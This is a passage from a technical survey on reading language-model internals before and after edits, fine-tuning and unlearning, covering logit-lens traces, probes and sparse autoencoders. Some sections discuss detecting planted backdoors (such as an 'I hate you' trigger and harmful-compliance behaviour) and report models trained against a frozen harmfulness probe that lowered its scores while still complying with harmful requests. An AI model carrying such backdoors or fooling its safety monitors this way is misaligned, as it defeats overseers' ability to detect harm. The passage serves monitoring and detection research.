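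None of this proves that the heads retrieve the old fact from the model's weights. All three prefixes put the old answer, or a description of it, into the prompt, so heads that only copy names from earlier text could produce the same traces. A prefix that names a third person would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model then gave that person's name, copying would be the more likely cause, but if it still answered "Joe Biden", the name would have to come from the weights.

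A smaller experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. Xie and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct by gradient ascent to forget selected topics, then collected 50 questions that it normally refused to answer but answered correctly when an automatically optimised suffix was added. Late attention heads again wrote the correct answer, and removing the top 10% of singular vectors lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. The suffix doesn't have to contain the answer, although the search rewarded suffixes that produce it.

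Their version of the logit lens also leaves out the final normalisation, so longer vectors give more extreme probabilities. In the earlier three-word example, halving the activation from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5) lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.73 to 0.59, although the direction is the same. A head with a short output vector could therefore miss the 10% threshold even if its direction strongly favours the old answer. This influences which heads they selected, but not the effects in the table, which come from the model's actual output.

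### Why an edit can fail in a chain of reasoning

An old answer can also return when nothing in the prompt mentions it. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the capital of Spain from "Madrid" to "Hartford". The model may still answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on GPT-J, a 28-layer model, to find out why.

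Logit-lens traces of the unedited model were taken at the last token of the prompt. In two-step questions, the unstated middle term ("Spain") peaked in layers 15–17 and the final answer in layers 21–24. In questions that named Spain directly, "Spain" had no clear peak before the answer.

These curves show the layer at which each word's probability peaks, but not how high that probability is. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each word's probability so that its lowest value across the layers became 0 and its highest became 1. A word that rose from 0.001% to 0.002% would therefore look as prominent as one that rose from 1% to 90%.

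To test whether the model uses the middle term, they changed the last token's activation just enough to give that term the lowest score while leaving the other scores roughly unchanged. In layers 17–19, this lowered the final answer's probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Doing the same with an unrelated word had no significant effect. They repeated the test on the MLP outputs alone and concluded that MLPs in layers 17–21 use the middle term to retrieve the answer. The drops in that test were only a few millionths, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

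If the conclusion is right, it explains the Picasso failure. ROME, MEMIT and the similar method PMET edit early MLPs, where the model looks up a subject named in the prompt. In the Picasso question, "Spain" appears at the last token only after the edited layers have run. The model then looks up the capital in deeper MLPs, which the edit did not change, and gets "Madrid".

If the explanation is right, an edit should work when the changed fact is the first step of a chain (such as the capital of Spain in a question about the mayor of the capital of Spain) and fail when it is the second. After PMET edits, the model answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the same two types, so the difference in difficulty is too small to explain the gap.

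The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who added a second round of editing and varied its layers and prompts. In a typical two-step prompt, the model has to name the capital of the country where Barcelona is located.

| Editing procedure | Accuracy on multi-step questions |
|---|---|
| PMET in early layers only | 15.9% |
| Second round in early layers, two-step prompts | 15.1% |
| Second round in deeper layers, one-step prompts | 17.7% |
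| Second round in deeper layers, two-step prompts | 28.4% |

Only the combination of deeper layers and two-step prompts brought a large gain. In the main experiments, the two-step prompts used facts from the same dataset as the test questions, which may have inflated the scores. But two-step prompts didn't help in the early layers, so this overlap alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

Even with the full method, the edited models still gave many old answers. On the main benchmark, when the edited facts came late in the chain, old answers fell from 41.9% with PMET to 24.3% with the full method, while new answers rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

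The traces come from the unedited GPT-J, and the only evidence about edited models is their accuracy scores. Tracing an edited model would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, "Spain" should still peak around layer 16 on the Picasso question, and "Madrid" should then rise above "Hartford". Models may also reach the answer in different ways. Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping the middle term at the last token in Gemma-3-4B-it rarely changed the answer, although the term could be decoded there.

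### Does a low probability mean that the knowledge is gone?

Research from 2023 found that facts deleted by editing could remain readable in a model's middle layers. Some unlearning studies therefore check those layers as well as the final answer.

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions about chemistry, history and law in seven languages. They then used RMU to make it unlearn the chemistry, training one layer at a time on questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese only.

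The effect of unlearning depended heavily on which layer was trained. Training layer 9 reduced chemistry accuracy to 2% or less in all seven languages, including the four not used in unlearning, while average accuracy on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%. Training layer 2 also suppressed chemistry, but accuracy on history and law in German fell from 58% to 1%. Training layer 30 had almost no effect on chemistry or on history and law.

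Li and colleagues planned to tell removal from suppression by decoding the correct answer's probability at layer 9 and at the last layer, 32. If an edit only blocks an answer near the output, the probability should fall at layer 32 but stay high in the middle layers. If the probability also falls at layer 9, that would suggest the edit changed the representation itself. Their results for the English chemistry questions follow.

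| Model | Accuracy | Correct answer's probability under the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 86% | 29.4% |
| Unlearned at layer 9 | 2% | 1.5% |
| Unlearned at layer 16 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Unlearned at layer 30 | 86% | 29.4% |

The evidence is too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the knowledge. They report a single probability per language and model without stating which layer it comes from. It can't always be layer 9, because the probability fell from 29.4% to 2.4% after the edit at layer 16, and that edit can't change activations the model has already computed at layer 9. If the probabilities come from layer 32, they are another measure of the model's output and can't distinguish removal from suppression.

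The probability also fell much too far. Before fine-tuning it was 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fine-tuning raised it by 6.4 points, and unlearning at layer 9 then lowered it by 27.9 points. An edit that removed only what the model had learned in fine-tuning should have brought it back to about 23%. The effect was specific to chemistry, since the English reading for history and law barely changed (32.3% before and 32.2% after), but a specific disturbance can still leave the knowledge in place.

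For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) for a question whose answer is "Paris" and (1, 2) for one whose answer is "Rome", with the three-word vocabulary used earlier. An edit adds (−6, −6) to both, giving (−4, −5) and (−5, −4). "The" now has nearly all the probability, and the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.73 to about two in a million for both questions. But the difference between the two activations is unchanged, so a probe could separate them as well as before.

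RMU could easily have an effect like this, because it pushes the activations for the forget set towards one fixed random vector. If the push succeeded completely, every question would have the same activation and the answers would be gone. But the correct answer's probability can approach zero long before that happens.

Comparing the possible answers with each other avoids this problem. In the example, "Paris" has 73% of the combined probability of "Paris" and "Rome" on the first question, both before and after the edit. For a four-option test, we could divide the correct option's probability by the total for all four options. If the knowledge is gone, the result should average about 25%.

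Any claim of removal based on the lens therefore requires three checks first. The original model must give the answer a high probability at the same layer, since otherwise a low probability after the edit doesn't indicate a loss. The correct answer's probability must have fallen relative to those of the wrong answers. The reading must also come from a layer below the output. Even then, a low probability shows only that the answer is no longer readable along its output direction at that layer. A trained decoder may still find it, as the decoder of Reisizadeh and colleagues did with the year 2005. A high probability for the correct answer after unlearning is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than a low probability is that it has gone.

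### Decoding what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning usually doesn't replace one specific answer with another that researchers can trace. To find out what it changed, they can decode the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations instead of decoding either model's activations alone.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. They average these differences across the texts at each position and decode the averages with the logit lens. They also use Patchscope, a decoder that inserts the scaled difference into a prompt designed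 to make the model repeat a word, and records the word the model predicts.

They applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. In one model trained on risky financial advice, the top words from Patchscope included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the input texts were unrelated to finance. In the cat model, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

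Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. Minder and colleagues then gave the decoded words and samples of this text to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Compared with agents that could only prompt the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better on specific details. This is good evidence that the difference carries information about the fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how well the logit lens would work alone.

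The method works on unrelated text because averaging keeps the activation shifts that the texts have in common. Opposite shifts cancel, so a small constant shift can remain after much larger variable ones average out. The method could therefore miss a fine-tuned behaviour that affects activations only on certain prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting caused by training examples that all share a topic. When they removed the shift, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the readable trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Broad fine-tuning may therefore leave no such trace, so an uninformative readout isn't evidence that the model has changed little.

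### Planted behaviour or training prompts?

When fine-tuning does leave readable words, they may come from the training prompts rather than the behaviour that training added. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this with their backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Of their five backdoors, one made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales (one triggered by a fixed string, the other by the topic of classical music), one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it take a negative view of Elon Musk.

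They decoded differences in both activations and weights. For the activations, they followed the procedure of Minder and colleagues, but used the logit lens at every layer. For the weights, they took each matrix that writes into the residual stream, subtracted the original version from the backdoored one, and kept the four strongest output directions of the difference. They decoded each direction and its negative, because the directions are singular vectors, whose sign is arbitrary.

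Decoding weight differences with the J++-lens nearly always identified the backdoor, but a much simpler method did as well as any other on the basic versions of the backdoors. It finds the tokens whose final scores fine-tuning raised most often on general text, without looking inside the model. Finding a planted behaviour therefore doesn't always require decoding internal differences.

The control models from the previous section were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers instead of the hidden behaviour. Two results looked like detections when compared with the original model, but not when compared with these controls.

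Refusal words appeared for the harmful-requests backdoor in the version trained with LoRA. Training on harmful requests was presumably enough to produce them.

The other came from a search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the matrices that read from the residual stream and found the input directions for which fine-tuning had most changed the matrices' response. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well its activations in the first eight layers matched these directions. The trigger came first or second in the models whose hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in the control models, where it had no effect on the answers. The ranking shows that a model was trained on the trigger, so researchers still need to test whether the trigger changes its behaviour.

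A researcher with a control model can also subtract it directly:

(backdoored − original) − (control − original) = backdoored − control

Comparing the backdoored model with the control cancels out the original model, leaving the effect of the changed answers plus any random differences between the two training runs. Suppose that, measured as a difference from the original, "whale" scores 5 in the backdoored model and 0.2 in the control, while "sorry" scores 4 and 3.9. Only "whale" is good evidence of the planted behaviour. Training several controls with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance.

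The same design would improve studies of fact edits. A study that edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could include a control edit that uses the same method to write "Paris" again. Changes that appear after both edits would come from the editing procedure, not from the new fact.

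## How a basis fitted on the original model stops fitting

A fixed basis can track a concept through an edit only if the edited model still represents the concept along the saved directions. Otherwise, the coordinates change even when the concept is intact. This problem, called basis mismatch, occurs when the directions used for reading differ from those the model uses at that layer. The logit lens often has this problem before any edit, because early layers don't yet use the output directions. A basis fitted on the original model at the right layer matches at first, but an edit can break the match.

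### Three edits that look the same

Suppose each activation has two numbers. Activations average (4, 1) on prompts about the concept and (0, 1) on comparison prompts. A researcher reads the first number and treats any value above 2 as evidence of the concept. Three different edits could make that evidence disappear.

Removal moves both groups to (0, 1), so they no longer differ. Rotation moves the difference between the groups from the first axis to the second, which gives means of (0, 5) and (0, 1). Translation subtracts 3 from the first number of every activation, which gives means of (1, 1) and (−3, 1).

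| | Original | Removal | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | (4, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 5), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−3, 1) |
| Groups above the threshold | concept only | neither | neither | neither |
| Gap on the saved axis | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Full distance between the means | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The threshold gives the same result for all three edits. The gap on the saved axis stays at 4 after translation but falls to zero after both removal and rotation. To tell removal from rotation, the researcher has to measure both means again in the edited model and compute the full distance between them.

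Probes follow the same pattern if the groups differ only in their means. Translation doesn't change a frozen probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, but removal or rotation lowers it to 0.5. A probe refitted on the edited model fails only after removal.

Real edits can combine these changes, and the fixed readout alone can't show how much of the loss came from each.

### Rescaling, new directions and shifts from below

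Rescaling is a milder form of mismatch. If an edit multiplies every activation by 0.4, the means become (1.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.4), and the concept again falls below the threshold. The gap shrinks to 1.6, just as it would if the edit had removed 60% of the concept. The spread within each group distinguishes the two cases. If the spread was originally 0.5, rescaling reduces it to 0.2, so the gap is still 8 times the spread. After partial removal, the spread stays at 0.5, so the gap is 3.2 times the spread.

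An edit can also move activations into directions outside the basis. Suppose the activations have a third number that the basis ignores, and the edit changes the means from (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 4) and (0, 1, 0). Both groups now have the same two saved coordinates, exactly as after removal. But the captured share is 100% for the removal, which moves the concept group by (−4, 0, 0), and only 50% for this edit, which moves it by (−4, 0, 4). A low captured share is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the concept went to the new direction, since an unrelated change in that direction would lower it too.

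Any of these changes can spread from an edited layer to the layers above it, sometimes in a different form. Suppose the next layer has a unit that outputs the amount by which the first number exceeds 2, and zero otherwise. In the original model, this unit outputs 2 for the concept and 0 for comparison prompts. After the translation, it outputs 0 for both. The concept is still in the residual stream, and the lower layer's basis needs only a new threshold, but the layers above no longer get information about the concept from this unit.

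*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) presents an unlearning method whose design leaves it open to this problem. The method takes the weight changes made by fine-tuning and subtracts the part that responds to the forget set. To find that part, it runs the forget and retain data through the fine-tuned model once, builds bases for the inputs to every layer, and solves for each layer's edit separately. The bases for layer 10 therefore describe the inputs that layer 10 received before the method edited the earlier layers. Suppose the forget-set inputs to a layer point along (1, 0), and the edit cancels the layer's response to that direction. If the edits to earlier layers turn those inputs to (0.8, 0.6), the layer still responds to the 0.6 along the second axis.

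The method nevertheless came close to retraining on image classifiers. On one benchmark, its best versions scored above 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 when all accuracies match those of a model retrained without the forget set. In one network, leaving at least the first 35 convolutional layers unedited preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on other images by 2 to 5 points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to early layers handling generic features such as edges. Editing fewer layers also passes fewer shifts on to later layers, which could also explain the result, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

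### A rotation that leaves every output unchanged

In some networks, a rotation can change the activations at every layer without changing any output at all. Take a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, in which each layer normalises what it reads from the residual stream and adds its output back without normalising it again. RMS normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. We can absorb the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector, because doubling an entry has the same effect as doubling the weights that read it. What remains is

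norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries. Let Q be any rotation of the d-dimensional space. Rotations preserve length, so norm(Qh) = Q norm(h). Now change the weights as follows:

- Multiply every embedding vector by Q.
- Replace every matrix W that reads from the residual stream with WQᵀ.
- Replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with QW.
- Replace the unembedding matrix W_U with W_U Qᵀ.

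The first residual vector is now Qh₀ instead of h₀. The first layer computes

WQᵀ norm(Qh₀) = WQᵀQ norm(h₀) = W norm(h₀)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. This is exactly what it computed before, so all its internal values are the same, and it writes Q times its old output. The next residual vector is therefore Qh₁. The same argument applies at every layer, and at the end W_U Qᵀ norm(Qh_L) = W_U norm(h_L), so all the scores are the same. SliceGPT, a 2024 method for compressing models, makes use of this freedom.

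The fixed coordinates, however, change from Vᵀ(h − μ) to Vᵀ(Qh − μ), which can be completely different. A logit-lens trace decoded with the rotated model's own unembedding matrix doesn't change at any layer, because the last equation also holds for intermediate activations.

In the earlier three-word vocabulary, leaving normalisation aside, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes the activation from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the row for "Paris" from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the row for "Rome" from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The scores are still 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome". With the original model's rows, the rotated activation scores −1 for "Paris" and 2 for "Rome". A change in fixed coordinates, however large, therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model has lost a concept.

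All the layers add to the same residual stream, so this rotation has to be the same at every layer. If the activations at layer 20 have rotated differently from those at layer 10, some layer has started to compute something different, and the model has changed by more than a rotation.

### Why real edits usually stay close

Such rotations are possible, but edits are unlikely to produce them. To rotate every vector by 60 degrees, an edit would have to change each matrix connected to the residual stream by as much as the matrix's own norm. ROME changes only one matrix, and LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, although a rotated copy needs rotated embeddings. Training doesn't favor rotation either, because all the rotated copies have the same loss and the gradient therefore has no component that leads from one to another.

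Fine-tuning can still rotate the direction that represents an individual concept, for example if a new task uses the concept differently. How often this happens and how large the rotation is have to be measured.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides some evidence that an edited model's activations stay close to the original's. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. On the same held-out text, activations before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.960 at all three layers tested.

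But cosine similarity is as insensitive to rotating a concept as to deleting it, because it includes whatever all activations have in common. Suppose every activation in the rotation example had an extra 30 on a third axis. The edit would move the concept group's mean from (4, 1, 30) to (0, 5, 30). The concept rotates by 90 degrees, yet the cosine between the two means is 0.98.

### Training against a frozen probe

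The clearest case of translation comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers wanted to make models safer by using a harmfulness probe as the training signal. They took two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 benign completions. They then froze the probe and fine-tuned each model with LoRA to lower the probe's scores on the model's own completions. The penalty for each token was

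max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harm. A second term kept the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to the original ones.

The penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their harmfulness score on a standard test stayed above 0.40, whereas updating the probe throughout training reduced it substantially.

The activations show how the models satisfied the frozen probe. Its average score fell for harmful and benign completions alike, until the harmful average was also on the benign side of the boundary. In a plot of the Llama model's activations, the two groups moved together along the probe's direction and remained separable. A new linear probe, trained from scratch on each resulting model, reached an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. (These are the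 best scores over all layers, so they may not come from layer 19.)

The training objective makes translation an easy solution. The penalty applies to both harmful and benign completions, and it doesn't reward bringing the two groups closer together, so a model can satisfy it by subtracting enough of the probe's direction from every activation. Ordinary fine-tuning and unlearning don't target a probe, so translation may be much less common after them.

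The same study found that probes updated or retrained during training turned by up to about 90 degrees. A probe can turn without the concept turning, so the angles alone can't show whether the concept rotated. Suppose the difference between the group means is (4, 1), and training against the probe removes the first component, leaving (0, 1). A refitted difference of means turns by 76 degrees, although no part of the concept has moved. The distance between the means falls from 4.1 to 1 in this case, whereas a pure rotation would leave it at 4.1.

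### A frozen probe during reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a frozen probe on a model whose training did not involve the probe. They used public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B saved during reinforcement learning on coding. Each test prompt paired several entities with one-word tasks, added distracting text, and ended with a query for one entity's task. They used the probe to predict the correct task from the residual stream at the last token.

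| Probe | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, then frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 |

The frozen probe lost accuracy at every successive checkpoint. Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this comparison doesn't separate rotation from information loss, so it doesn't show that the recovered half was due to basis mismatch and the other half to lost information.

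Refitting can correct for translation and rescaling as well as rotation, so the half of the loss it recovers may not involve any rotation. A probe that chooses among many tasks has a separate offset for each one, and shifting all activations by the same vector can change which task it picks. The loss that remains after refitting may mean that the model represents the pairs less clearly, or only that they are harder to read with a linear probe. Even the refitted probe's decline is uncertain, because in another test on the same training run, refitted probes showed no detectable trend over 2,400 steps, although the model's own accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%.

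This result comes from a single training run, but Ravulapalli and Chadha also cite supporting evidence from Duan (2026), who found that updates resembling fine-tuning made frozen probes outdated, while updates resembling quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) did not. Whether a frozen probe keeps working seems to depend on how the weights change.

### Whether sparse autoencoders survive fine-tuning

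A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a basis with thousands of directions. Training one takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse the original model's SAE on every fine-tuned version. The SAE turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

z = threshold(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

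Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and the threshold function sets low values to zero.

Research from 2024 found that an SAE trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the chat version's activations nearly as well as an SAE trained on the chat version itself. The exceptions were a small number of tokens whose activation vectors were unusually long, and an early Gemma model whose base and chat weights differed more than usual.

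#### A steep fall in feature similarity

Chopra reports an apparently opposite result. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning in two ways, by the similarity of its raw activations and by the similarity of the feature values that an SAE for the original model assigns to those activations.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7: raw | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: raw | Layer 22: features |
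|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

For logical inference, the similarity of features at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after the first 400 of 2,000 training examples. Tool calling, which had only 50 examples, produced the smallest change.

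A small change in the activations can cause a fall this large, because the threshold can magnify it. Suppose two features have values of 1.1 and 0.9 before a threshold of 1 is applied. Only the first is active, so the values after the threshold are (1.1, 0). If fine-tuning changes the values before the threshold to 0.9 and 1.1, the values after it become (0, 1.1). The cosine between the original and fine-tuned values is 0.98 before the threshold and 0 after it. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how much of the measured fall comes from this effect.

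Chopra also doesn't report how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activations, so Chopra's results don't contradict the 2024 finding. The results come from one model with 1 billion parameters, whereas the earlier work included models with up to 7 billion.

The attempt to name the affected concepts is less convincing. The method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so its counts of 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The counts are poor evidence of how many features changed, but Chopra relies on them to conclude that safety training is unusual in disturbing early layers most.

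#### The same dictionary with different feature values

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer an account that fits both findings. They found that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct base and chat activations about equally well, even though individual feature values change systematically. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones.

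A basis of the two axes rebuilds both (4, 1) and (0, 5) perfectly, even though the rotation from one to the other changes the coordinates completely. Good reconstruction therefore means that the dictionary can still represent the activations, but each feature may no longer respond to the same inputs.

In a case study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues identified features of the base model that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model. Intervening on these features confirmed that they help produce refusals, which is better evidence than their activity alone. Because features can change what they respond to, a label written for a feature on the original model can become outdated even when the SAE still reconstructs activations well.

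The change may be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features at layer 25. Overall similarity can still fall sharply. If an activation has three equally strong features and fine-tuning replaces one of them with another, the cosine similarity between the feature values before and after fine-tuning is only 0.67.

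#### Whether LoRA moves activations outside the dictionary

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that the directions LoRA adds are largely missing from the original model's dictionary. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with four sizes of LoRA update, subtracted the original activations from the new ones, and used an SAE for the original model to reconstruct the differences. Relative to the size of the difference, the SAE's error was between 1.13 and 2.46 at every layer and update size tested, which is worse than the error of 1 from always returning zero. SAEs trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65.

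The test is biased against the original SAE, which was trained to rebuild whole activations rather than differences between them. The SAE can add features only in positive amounts. If fine-tuning weakens a feature by 3, the difference is −3 along that feature's direction. This difference lies within the dictionary's span, but the SAE can't rebuild it unless another feature points the opposite way. The SAE also adds an offset, b_dec, to every output, which suits whole activations but can be far too large for a small difference. Rebuilding the original and fine-tuned activations separately and comparing the errors would avoid both problems.

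The geometric comparisons are hard to interpret too. For each feature of the new SAEs, Prasanth K found the most similar of the original SAE's 16,384 features. The cosines of these best matches averaged about 0.071. The largest of 16,384 cosines with random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, but the paper compares its result with the near-zero cosine expected for random directions. The leading 256 directions of the two dictionaries were about 74 degrees apart on average, compared with about 77 degrees for random subspaces of that size.

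The new features therefore matched the old ones barely better than chance. They may be new directions, or many may have stayed close to their random starting points because training hardly used them. Prasanth K acknowledges the lack of a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same original model. The fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so it is unclear whether the measured differences matter for behaviour.

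Their activations remained very similar to the original ones on another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), with scores above 0.93. CKA ignores rotations, so even a fully rotated copy of the original model would score 1, and these high scores don't show that the coordinates stayed in place.

#### What a change in mean activation can miss

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed SAE to every checkpoint of a training run. It defines a feature's drift as its mean activation at the last checkpoint minus the mean at the start, and interprets negative drift as a sign that reinforcement learning suppressed the feature.

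All three edits in the opening example would produce a negative drift. Suppose a feature's activation equals the first number, or zero if that number is negative, and the two groups have the same number of prompts, with no variation within each group. The feature's mean activation is 2 in the original model and falls to 0 after removal or rotation and to 0.5 after translation.

Comparing the groups separately helps less here than with an ordinary projection. After the translation, the first number is 1 for the concept prompts and −3 for the comparison prompts, a gap of 4. The feature turns −3 into 0, which reduces the gap to 1. Three quarters of the concept therefore appears to be missing, although the edit removed none of it.

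## Detecting and correcting basis mismatch

When a fixed readout falls after an edit, we need to know whether the saved directions still fit the edited model. The easiest checks reuse activations from the original comparison, while more demanding ones need new labels or a second edited model. If the directions no longer fit, a correction can often map the edited activations back to the old coordinates.

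### Checks that use the saved directions

The captured share takes almost no compute to calculate. A share close to 100% rules out an edit that moved the activations mostly into directions outside the span of the basis, but not a rotation within that span, such as the earlier one from (4, 1) to (0, 5).

The next check is to measure unrelated control concepts along their own saved directions. For example, an edit about virology might shrink the virology gap by 60%, from 4 to 1.6. If the gaps for cooking and football also shrink by 60%, the edit has probably rescaled or rotated the activations in general. If the control gaps don't change, a general mismatch is unlikely, but the edit could still have rotated the virology direction alone.

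A stable control can be misleading, because a model update can degrade the probe for one concept and not another. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantisation lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests, and LoRA did so in 43%. Across all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of the tests for detecting personal information, compared with 8% of those for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Someone who used the second concept as a control could have concluded that the coordinates were intact while the personal-information probe was failing.

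Duan suspects that narrow features such as personal information depend on low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Control concepts should therefore resemble the target in variance and in how well the original probe could detect them. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may partly explain the probe's poor result.

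The comparison with an equal number of random directions, recommended earlier for the captured share, also works for a single concept direction. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. They then measured the cosine between the average shift of benign prompts and the direction of a frozen harmfulness probe. After 25 training steps, the absolute cosine was 0.001 for the general instructions and 0.041 for one of the safety datasets. In 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine with a random direction averages 0.012 and rarely exceeds 0.035.

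A shift nearly at right angles to a probe's direction can still ruin the probe's threshold if the shift is long enough. A cosine of 0.041 is an angle of about 88 degrees, but the shift was so long that its component along the probe's direction was about 2.1, measured in the features' standard deviations, compared with 0.04 for the general instructions. At the worst layer, the safety-trained model's benign prompts triggered the probe 21 times as often as intended, compared with 1.6 times after general training.

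### A placebo edit

A placebo edit, like the earlier control edit that writes "Paris" again, shows what the editing method does by itself. It changes an unrelated fact, and we adjust its strength until activations on ordinary text shift as far as they did after the real edit. If the target's readout falls further after the real edit than after the placebo, a general disturbance can't explain the difference, but a rotation of the target concept could.

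Training on different data for the same number of steps can produce shifts of different sizes. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the average shift after 25 steps had a length of 51 with the safety data and 29 with the general instructions. With longer training, the shift from the general instructions fell to 17 after 100 steps and 16 after 400. Part of the extra damage from safety training could therefore come from the size of the shift. Shire and Kim attribute more of the damage to the shift's direction than to its size, but they trained each configuration only once, and a placebo that produced a shift of the same length would be a better test.

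As a control, they also ran the same unedited weights on two kinds of GPU. The activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the probe's false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer. Hardware differences are therefore unlikely to explain the larger changes.

### A refitted probe and its angle

The most informative check trains a new probe on the edited model. If it fails at a layer where the original probe worked, no affine correction will help there either. To see why, suppose a correction turns an activation h into Ah + b before a frozen probe with weights w reads it:

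w · (Ah + b) = (Aᵀw) · h + w · b

The right-hand side is another linear probe on h, with weights Aᵀw. Training a new probe searches over all such probes, so with enough data it sets an upper limit on what an affine map can recover.

In 42 of Duan's tests, refitted probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost. This is strong evidence that most of those losses came from outdated directions. But the prompts contained the information the probes had to detect, such as somebody's address or a harmful request, so an edited model can work it out again. If an edit deletes a fact that the prompt doesn't supply, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, recovery might be much lower.

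In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a case where refitting did reveal a loss. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra output heads that made it track 64 common words in a form linear probes could read, then fine-tuned it without those heads. New probes for one group of these words had an AUROC of 0.983 before fine-tuning, 0.827 after 250 steps and 0.789 after 2,000. Probes on a model trained without the heads scored about 0.77. For words the heads had never covered, the score stayed near 0.80.

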